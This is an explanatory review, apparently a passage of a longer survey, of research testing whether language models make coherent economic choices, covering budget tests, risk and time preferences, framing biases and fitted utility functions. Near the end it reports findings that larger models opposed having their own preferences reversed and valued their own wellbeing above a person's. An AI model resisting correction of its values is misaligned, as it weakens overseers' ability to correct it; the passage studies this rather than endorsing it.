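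Budget tasks also require arithmetic, so a violation may result from a miscalculation. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies GARP to moral surveys by treating answers as purchases from a limited budget. The design does not ask models to work out which answers fit the budget, because they often got this wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' main format, a model could see its earlier answers whenever it made a new choice, so it could score well by copying whatever rule it had used in the first round.

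### Reading preferences from a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking every question in a separate session. They tested 12 models, none of which reasoned before answering. For each question, the model had to choose between two investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. In one example, the first portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10%, and the second had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

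A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(j) is the logit of token j, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the output more random. When the answer is A or B, the odds of A over B are exp((u(A) − u(B))/τ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with θ = u/τ. Economists call the version with any number of options the conditional logit model.

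The softmax formula is equivalent to a random utility model. Suppose we add independent noise τε to each logit u(j), where ε follows a lopsided bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel, and choose the token with the highest total. The quantity exp(−ε) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The token with the highest total also has the highest u(j)/τ + ε, which corresponds to the shortest of several waiting times, where token j's event happens exp(u(j)/τ) times a minute on average. The chance that token j's event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

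This equivalence holds for any prompt, even a meaningless one, because the logits in a single prompt are numbers and numbers always form a ranking. It is therefore not evidence that a model has preferences, so Buchanan and Foster tested whether the logits from different prompts were consistent with each other. They read the logits directly for seven open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. For the other five, they mostly estimated probabilities by repeating each question 20 to 50 times.

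They also showed each pair in both orders. Suppose the logit for A, the first option, is 3 higher than for B when A is the safer portfolio, and 1 higher when A is the riskier one. Half the difference between these gaps, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, is the preference for the safer portfolio, and their average, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, is the preference for the first position. Most of the tests use only the preference between portfolios, so they remove the effect of order before checking for consistency.

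### What the models passed and failed

| Test | What a score of 1 requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability is on the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Dominance | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is always the favourite | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradually improving a portfolio takes it through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | No cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
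| Identical portfolios | Both letters are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The completeness score measures only whether a model follows the answer format, since a forced choice hides any gaps in its preferences.

Buchanan and Foster give the range for transitivity as 0.957 to 1.000, but in their table Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. They scored a set of three portfolios only if the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Someone flipping a coin would then choose A over C half the time, so the baseline is 0.5, and nearly all the models did far better. But in a third of the comparisons one portfolio was better on both counts, which makes cycles easier to avoid.

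All 12 models passed the dominance test. Even this test is valid only if the chooser doesn't enjoy risk, since someone who does could reasonably prefer a slightly lower return with more risk.

Adding a worse third portfolio tests the same constant-ratio rule that biologists test with decoys. Buchanan and Foster call this rule independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many models scored low on it. They link the low scores to the models' sensitivity to position, but the index also penalizes decisiveness. If the third portfolio changes the odds from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1, the chance of choosing the favourite falls only from 99.99% to 99.9%, yet the score is 0.18. A change from 1:1 to 1.2:1 moves the chance more, from 50% to 55%, but scores 0.91. Llama 3.1 8B, whose logits responded least to the portfolios' returns and risks, had the best score of the 12 models. Gemma 4, whose logits responded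 most among the open-weight models, had the worst.

When the two portfolios were identical, nine models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option. This is harmless when the options are the same, but order also affected choices between different portfolios. Among the open-weight models, position determined the choice in none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of the pairs with a trade-off between return and risk, and 42% of the pairs where the portfolios were designed to be about equally good. When the researchers let four of the models reason before answering, the estimated effect of position grew in all four.

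### Installing a preference

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the degree of risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 10% and 30%. With β = 0.003, A is worth 4.6 and B is worth 7. With β = 0.011, A is worth 3.6 and B is worth −1. These values of β are close to the lowest and highest estimates, so the least risk-averse model would choose B and the most risk-averse would choose A. All 12 models were risk-averse by this measure.

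After correction for order, the function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on pairs that the researchers had selected to make β easy to estimate. On pairs drawn at random, it explained 48% to 71%, so it leaves out much of what determines a model's answers to more typical questions.

To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further) to have a known attitude to risk. For each pair, they calculated the logit gap that a chosen β would imply and adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer. They then estimated β from pairs that they had not used in training. The estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The researchers write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. By their standard errors neither does, but the differences are too small to matter much.

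The method can therefore recover a preference that has the assumed form. But the researchers trained these two models to follow the formula, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model has such a preference. Even after this training, the more risk-averse model produced cycles in five of 120 sets of portfolios.

### Training for consistency

Fine-tuning of this kind requires someone to decide how much risk a model should take. In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) suggests a way to train for consistency without making that decision. He starts from results like Afriat's theorem, which makes GARP an exact test of whether choices are consistent with maximizing a utility function. A developer could generate artificial budget problems, collect a model's answers and calculate 1 − CCEI. This number could serve as an evaluation score or a training penalty, without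 anyone having to label answers as correct.

Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictory choices across descriptions as violations. GPT-3.5 would then be penalized for changing its choices when prices are inverted. He points out that existing tests use only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that more data is cheap to collect from a language model. But Crawford and Tian showed that adding goods without adding budgets could make the test easier to pass.

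The same approach works for probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain. Someone who sells it a $1 bet on each outcome, for $0.60 and $0.50, collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. The penalty is the guaranteed profit divided by the total stakes, here $0.10/$2 = 0.05. A third version tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain a model's portfolio choices when the probabilities are unknown. Andrews found no such test of a language model.

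His paper is a proposal and reports no training experiments. In the closest example he cites, Aguiar and Kashaev trained a model to forecast consumers' choices rather than make its own. Training it on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP improved its predictions.

Andrews stresses that coherent choices can still be bad ones. A model could follow expected utility theory perfectly and still have terrible values or absurd beliefs. It could also reduce the budget penalty to zero by always spending half its money on each good, whatever the user needed. He therefore recommends using these penalties only alongside other training signals.

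### Stable preferences or a procedure?

A model might pass a budget test because it has stable preferences over the goods, or because it has learned a procedure for dividing points. Chen and colleagues' estimates of what GPT-3.5 preferred point towards a procedure:

| Task | What the weight measures | Weight, people | Weight, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Better outcome | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
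| Time | Money today | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Sharing | Money for oneself | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | Meat | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

The parameter ρ describes how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good, and 1 means switching completely. The estimates for people vary between tasks, but GPT-3.5's weights and values of ρ are all close to 0.5. A chooser who divided the points in proportion to what each point buys would get exactly 0.5 for both. If a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, this rule puts 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. The same rule can be applied to meat, risky assets and money for strangers. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 used it, but they provide little evidence that its choices depended on what the goods were.

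Taking on a persona can also change a model's preferences without changing how consistent its choices are. Wang and colleagues found that personas such as "mathematician" had no significant effect on CCEI scores, but significantly changed choices in 36% of comparisons in other economic games. GARP compares choices only within one run, so a model could pass with a different utility function for each persona. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

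*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of these tests depend on the prompt, the model and its version, and the kind of decision. A more direct test of stable preferences is whether a utility function fitted with one wording still fits with another. Buchanan and Foster estimated β with three wordings of the portfolio question. For Gemma 4, all three estimates were between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.00015, ranging from clear risk aversion to almost none. Yet Llama's transitivity score was at least 0.979 with every wording.

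## What risk attitudes, time preferences and biases do language models show?

Risk aversion, impatience and many well-known biases are compatible with coherent preferences. Someone who turns down every coin toss between winning $110 and losing $100 may be passing up money, but her choices don't contradict each other. A bias makes preferences inconsistent when it leads someone to rank the same options differently on different occasions, for instance because the question was reworded. Researchers have looked for both kinds of bias in language models, mostly using theories that psychologists developed to describe people.

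### Prospect theory and discounting

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected value. In the theory, people value gains and losses relative to where they start:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

The curvature σ is usually below 1, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the last. The loss aversion λ is usually above 1, so that losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also replace each probability p with a weight:

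w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, small chances get too much weight and large chances too little.

Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $5. The table adds one feature of the theory at a time, with σ = 0.8, λ = 2 and γ = 0.7:

| What the chooser takes into account | Win | Loss | Total | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 10.0 | −4.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
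| Curvature | 4.0 | −3.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Curvature and loss aversion | 4.0 | −6.5 | −2.5 | No |
| All three | 6.7 | −5.7 | 1.0 | Yes |

Loss aversion alone would make her turn the gamble down, but she accepts it because she treats the 10% chance of winning as if it were about 17%. Someone with fixed values of σ, λ and γ gives every gamble a number, so her preferences never form a cycle, even though they violate expected utility theory.

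An exponential discounter reduces the value of a payment by the same percentage for every day she has to wait. A hyperbolic discounter values an amount A after a delay of D days at A / (1 + kD), so each additional day reduces the value by a smaller percentage than the one before. With k = 0.013, which is typical of people, she values $100 in 100 days at 100 / 2.3, or about $43 now, so she would rather have $50 today.

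If both payments are 100 days further away, the $50 is worth 50 / 2.3 = $22 and the $100 is worth 100 / 3.6 = $28, so she prefers to wait for the $100. An exponential discounter who also valued $100 in 100 days at $43 would still choose the $50, because the extra delay reduces both values by the same percentage. The hyperbolic discounter has a coherent ranking on any given day, but she will switch to the $50 as the payments get closer.

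### Risk

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of bets:

| Option A | Option B | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B |

They also turned the winnings into losses, swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated chances with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

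The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, regardless of the order of the options. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always does so. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. Neither group chose much like people. The closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

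When past payoffs replaced stated probabilities, the conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value. The leading reasoning models' choices changed less, while people's choices moved slightly towards expected value.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. GPT-5.1 had a curvature of 0.87 and a weighting parameter of 0.81, almost identical to the human estimates of 0.87 and 0.79. This does not show that GPT-5.1 shares people's attitude to risk, because with its fitted values, prospect theory predicts the same choice as expected value in all three pairs. The human estimates also depend on which version of the theory is fitted. Under a more standard version, the curvature fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

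In the main version, people and GPT-5.1 differed most in decisiveness. People appeared to choose almost at random between losses, while GPT-5.1 was nearly deterministic. However, the human choice rates combine 360 individuals, so they would also look random if half of them firmly preferred one option and half firmly preferred the other.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with other gambles. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoned before answering, it switched from choosing a sure sum to choosing a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. When models answered without reasoning, their choices often depended little on expected value.

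Simply maximizing expected value leaves a model little room for a risk attitude of its own, but models may still differ in how cautious they are outside textbook gambles. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a simulated drone through wind, decide how urgently patients needed treatment, and divide money between more and less volatile assets. Participants also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a participant as bolder if it took more risk at the same danger rating.

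The six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in the medical and financial tasks. Two random orderings of six models would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. Five of the models also kept this order in the drone task, but Grok 4 moved from most cautious to boldest.

This could mean that most of the models have a general attitude to risk, but it could also result from how they use the rating scale. Suppose two models always act identically, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous than the other. The model with the higher ratings will seem bolder, because it takes the same risks despite rating them as more dangerous. If it always uses the scale this way, its position will be stable across tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with risk.

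The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because post-training pushes models towards an average of many people's preferences. But six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if their attitudes varied just as much. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell from behaviour alone where the attitudes come from.

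### Money now or later

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount each model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values money received in a year half as much as money received now.

A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's values closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbolic fit shows only the shape of the discounting, and how steep the discounting is depends on the parameter k. With k = 0.013 per day, $1,000 in five years would be worth only about $40 now. The main analysis also left out models without a consistent discount curve, so it does not show how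 common orderly discounting is.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured k in two ways. The first was a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The second, used only on the two Qwen models, varied the later amount in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer flipped.

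| Chooser | k, questionnaire | Median k, flip points | Flip points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | – | – |
| People | 0.013 | – | – |

All the models were much more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire, but the Qwen models looked less patient than people when measured by their flip points. Qwen3-4B's discount rate, k, reached 0.657 on one question. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving as one reason that the $31 would be available immediately.

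Tak and colleagues instead asked how much extra a model needed in order to wait. For a hyperbolic discounter, a later amount is as good as an immediate one when

later amount / immediate amount − 1 = kD

so the extra she needs is proportional to the delay. For 100 days, someone with k = 0.013 needs 130% more, and someone with k = 0.0016 needs 16% more. Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answered, needed less extra for longer delays, which no positive k can explain. Most of the other models had no orderly pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which needed more for longer delays with or without reasoning.

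These results may disagree partly because the researchers tested different models, and GPT-4o is probably much larger than the Qwen models. But Qwen3-4B also gave conflicting results under different methods. The questionnaire produces a value of k even for a model that does not discount. For example, a model that ignores the delay and waits whenever the later amount is noticeably larger will accept many of the later payments, so it will get a low k and look patient. Tak and colleagues would find that the delay made no difference to it.

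The search for flip points has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that each question has a single amount at which the answer changes. If a model's answers flip back and forth as the amount rises, the search can settle on any of these points. At one such point, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today in both cases.

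Position bias can also look like a time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first.

### Biases and inconsistencies

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models take more risks when they face losses, as prospect theory predicts for people. Five models chose between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky plan with the same expected payoff. Each scenario had a version about gains and one about losses. The table shows how often the models chose the safe plan:

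| Scenario | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sports final | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The same numbers had very different effects in different stories. When they faced losses, the models became much bolder in the sports final but more cautious about changing careers. The effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 only the mathematics. He concluded that the bias comes from the language of each scenario.

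However, the sports result may not be a bias. In the version about gains, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is enough to win. In the version about losses, the team is 15 points behind, so protecting the score means losing. A sensible coach would also play safe in the first case and take risks in the second. To show that wording alone changes a preference, an experimenter has to describe the same final outcomes in two ways.

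Ge and colleagues report that conversational models are highly sensitive to framing, but their score has a similar problem. A chooser gets full marks only if her preference reverses when gains become losses. If she prefers a certain $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000, and a certain loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000, she scores zero, even though she is coherently avoiding risk both times. Someone who avoids risk with gains but takes it with losses gets full marks, although prospect theory predicts this pattern. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

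Tak and colleagues tested for loss aversion by offering models coin tosses with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models weighted gains and losses about equally (λ was close to 1). Some models that answered without reasoning became more likely to accept a bet as the possible loss grew, which suggests that they misunderstood the task.

The researchers also asked models to price everyday objects such as mugs and notebooks. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect), but the models did the reverse. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B would sell an object for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy one. Selling prices remained below buying prices when the researchers described the object as an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy.

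The human pattern is compatible with coherent, loss-averse preferences, because giving up an object counts as a loss. It may lead people to miss some good trades, but it does not expose them to a money pump, as the reversed pattern could. If Qwen3-4B acted on its average prices, a dealer could repeatedly sell it a mug for $7.89 and buy the mug back for $5.17.

Most of the models also strongly preferred a bet with known chances to one with unknown chances. They could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Nearly always choosing the known urn may reflect an extreme version of people's aversion to ambiguity, but it is also consistent with maximizing expected utility if the model believes the other urn contains fewer than 25 red balls. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers would also have to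 offer bets on black. A model that preferred the known urn for both colours could not be maximizing expected utility with any single estimate of the mix.

Kahneman and Tversky's choices between $3,000 and $4,000 are a version of the Allais paradox, in which people violate the independence axiom. Testing for it requires two related pairs of gambles. Ge and colleagues' pair with a certain $3,500 resembles one of these, but their experiment lacks the matching pair. Tak and colleagues tested independence directly by adding the same third gamble to both options, and models did better when they reasoned. But Tak and colleagues instructed the models to maximize their monetary gain, so the test measures whether models can follow that instruction, not whether they would make the Allais choices without it.

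Buchanan and Foster added a worse third portfolio to a choice between two and measured how the odds between the original two changed. Those odds can change without either portfolio being chosen more often, so the test does not establish whether models respond to decoys as the frogs did.

### Where might the biases come from?

Language models could pick up biases by imitating human text. This would help explain why the story matters so much in Payne's experiment and why the effect disappears without a story. But if models simply copied people's choices, they would not have reversed the endowment effect.

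Language models may instead imitate what people write about choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user. In the human study they used for comparison, heroin users discounted the future about twice as steeply as other people. But when the model reasoned first, it mostly chose to wait, and wrote that delaying gratification might help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to respond with fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Fear makes people more cautious, but not usually to that extent.

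Models might also have memorized famous experiments. Payne wrote new scenarios with three options instead of the usual two, so the models could not have memorized answers to them. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in well-known gambles for the same reason, though their first pair is one of Kahneman and Tversky's with both prizes divided by 25. A model that recognized a gamble might still give either the typical human answer or the one that maximizes expected value, so recall alone does not predict which bias will appear.

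The most direct evidence is about post-training. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that versions trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to maximizing expected value. They also tested Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of post-training. When probabilities were stated, the reasoning version was already highly decisive after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages changed little.

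Later training seems to have mattered more, however, when the models were given lists of past payoffs. The smaller reasoning model's fitted decisiveness for gains was 22 after the first stage. It rose to 1,000, the highest value allowed, after the next stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Even the earliest versions compared had already had some post-training, so the results do not show which biases came from pre-training on text.

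## Can a utility function be fitted to a language model's choices?

Experiments with budgets, bets and delayed payments involve only a few goods, mostly money. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one utility function could describe a model's preferences about almost anything. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.

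### From answers to scores

Every question was a forced choice between two outcomes. The researchers presented the outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" In most experiments, they asked each question ten times because a model's answers can vary. They also swapped the order of the two options and averaged the results, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

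Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would take a lot of work, so the researchers used earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next. They first asked about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and used the answers to estimate a score for each outcome. They then asked about untested pairs with similar scores, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons, updated all the scores, and repeated the process. This saves effort because a model's choice is harder to predict when the scores are close, as with a kayak and a horse, than when they are far apart. A model will almost certainly prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, so asking about that pair would add little information.

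The scores are the average utilities in a Thurstone model. Suppose a language model chooses the horse over the kayak in nine out of ten answers when the horse comes first and in five out of ten when it comes second. That makes 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the fit gives the horse an average utility of 0.6 and the kayak 0.2, both with a variance of 0.3, it predicts

P(horse over kayak) = Φ( (0.6 − 0.2) / √(0.3 + 0.3) ) = Φ(0.52) ≈ 70%

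Most pairs will not match this closely, because the horse's score also has to explain how the horse fared against every other outcome.

To test the fit, the researchers predicted the model's answers on pairs they had not used to estimate the scores. They counted a prediction as correct if it favoured the same outcome as the model's answers did, so a prediction of 51% for the horse would also have counted as correct. This measure shows whether the scores rank outcomes correctly, but not whether the gaps between the scores are the right size.

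### What the 23 models showed

The utility functions were more accurate for larger models, although researchers dispute whether coherence rises with scale. The larger models were also more decisive, and the order of the options affected their answers less. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices.

This is strong evidence against random answers but weaker evidence of a detailed ranking. Suppose a model could only sort the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, and chose at random between outcomes in the same group. It could produce a cycle only when all three outcomes came from one group, so its cycle rate would be about 1/36 × 25%, or 0.7%. Scores that put the groups in the right order would predict about 92% of its choices between random pairs. Its lack of a finer ranking would show up mainly as indecision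 on the one pair in six where both outcomes are in the same group.

Outcomes of a single kind make a harder test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstone utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with a separate ranking for each of four kinds of outcome:

| Outcomes compared | Average accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
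| Lives saved, by religion | 98.6% |
| Lives saved, by animal species | 93.7% |
| Lives saved, by country | 93.4% |
| Political policies | 92.1% |

The lowest accuracy for any model on any list was 88.9%. The first three lists mention numbers of lives, so a model that prefers saving more lives can easily choose between the options in many pairs. The policies can't be compared this way, but the fit was nearly as good for them.

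Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. They estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the prizes' utilities. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of victories by the individual Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances.

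This result shows more than a good fit would, because preferences can be coherent without following expected utility. But when a gamble's two prizes have similar utilities, any model that ranks the gamble between them will have a small error.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as a means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Say hard work gives someone a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives her a 20% chance. If promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, hard work should be worth 0.7 and coasting 0.2. For each scenario, the researchers looked for values of the two endings that would best explain the model's utilities for both starting points and both endings. The fit was better for larger models, and much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less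 likely. They took these results as evidence that models value some outcomes instrumentally. However, a model that approved of hard work for its own sake could have similar utilities.

Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. If there were ten paintings to choose from, a random answer would match only 10% of the time, so the two ways of asking agree fairly well, though both measure stated preferences.

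The models had similar utilities, especially the more capable ones. Most models' preferences over 150 US policy proposals clustered closely, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning bias. Larger models tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. They were also more opposed than smaller models to having their own preferences reversed, especially strong preferences. The researchers found this opposition concerning but noted that it does not show models actively resisting such changes.

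They also tried to change the utilities of Llama 3.1 8B by training it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. To simulate the assembly, they had the larger Llama 3.3 70B answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

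### How many lives is one life worth?

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these ratios, which GPT-4o never stated, from its choices between outcomes that involved different groups and numbers of people.

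The calculation has two stages. First, each combination of a group and a number gets its own score, just like the horse and the kayak. Nothing in this stage requires 100 lives to score higher than ten. The researchers then fit a curve to each group's scores:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives and b is the utility of saving one, because ln 1 = 0. The slope a determines how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100. The researchers left out any group whose scores fit its curve poorly (a mean squared error above 0.05).

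Suppose the curve is 0.4 ln N + 0.9 for Japanese lives and 0.4 ln N for American lives. One Japanese life then has a utility of 0.9. To find how many American lives are worth the same, we solve 0.4 ln N = 0.9, which gives

N = e^(0.9/0.4) = e^2.25 ≈ 9.5

These numbers are invented, but they show how modest differences in utility can become a ratio of about ten to one. They also show how sensitive the ratio is to errors, because both the slope and the gap between the curves are in the exponent:

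| Slope a (both countries) | Gap in b | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 39.1 |

The cut-off of 0.05 allows a typical score to miss the curve by √0.05, or about 0.22. An error of that size in the gap would change the ratio in the example by a factor of about 1.7. The error in the gap is probably smaller, because each curve uses scores for several numbers of lives and the errors in those scores partly cancel.

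If the two slopes differ, the ratio also depends on where the conversion starts. With a slope of 0.5 for Japanese lives and 0.4 for American lives, one Japanese life is worth 9.5 American lives, but one American life is worth about a sixth of a Japanese life rather than 1/9.5. Mazeika and colleagues combined the conversions in both directions to get a single rate.

A high ratio can mean either that a model responds strongly to the people's country or that it responds weakly to their number. Suppose every outcome in the original example has a variance of 0.5. The model will then choose one Japanese life over one American life 82% of the time, but two Japanese lives over one only 61% of the time. If it ignored the numbers, the slope would be zero and no number of American lives would be worth one Japanese life. This would be a strange way to answer, but it would not mean that the model had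 compared a million deaths with one and decided that the million mattered less.

### Newer models, similar ratios

The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, used a similar method on newer models and also found large ratios. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one black life was worth about as much as eight white lives, and one South Asian life about as much as 18. For GPT-5, all groups' lives were worth almost the same except white people's, which were worth a twentieth of anyone else's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results to GPT-5. All the models favoured women over men, but the ratios were usually much smaller than those between races. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a man's life was worth about two-thirds of a woman's.

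Grok 4 Fast was the only model with roughly equal values across race and sex. Arctotherium believes that the model's developer, xAI, deliberately made it this way, because equal values are close to Elon Musk's own views, but offers no direct evidence from the model's training.

Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied that it valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category, at about 7,000 times the value of agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But "illegal aliens" ranked second from the bottom, just above those agents. The two labels refer to largely the same people, so they should have had similar values if the ratios measured how much the model valued those people's lives. At least some of the difference must come from the words, perhaps because "illegal aliens" appears more often in hostile writing.

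These reruns make it unlikely that the ratios were a quirk of GPT-4o. But they used a similar method, so they cannot show that the method measures the value of a life.

### Preferring the news

Another objection is that when a model prefers one "observation about the state of the world" to another, it may only be judging which would be better news. Someone might reasonably be more pleased to hear that she is getting a kayak than that a stranger has recovered from an illness, since strangers recover every day. That doesn't mean she would let a stranger die to get a kayak.

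News is also evidence about what led up to it. If a hundred people have survived cholera in a city that usually has clean water, something has gone badly wrong with the water supply. The same news is simply good in a city where cholera is common, because it reveals little new about the water. A model could therefore prefer the second report even if it valued everyone's life equally. The effect is probably weaker for terminal illness, which exists everywhere, but models may still infer different things from the same news about different countries.

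One critic informally reran the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with each option stating both who would be saved and who would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller but did not disappear. The two versions of the question should mean the same thing under the interpretation that Mazeika and colleagues' ratios suggest.

This objection affects how the ranking should be interpreted. "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" sounds like a prediction of what the model would do if it had to choose whom to save, but the experiment did not give it that choice. The objection doesn't weaken the evidence of coherence, because someone can rank pieces of news without forming a cycle.

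### How stable are the utilities?

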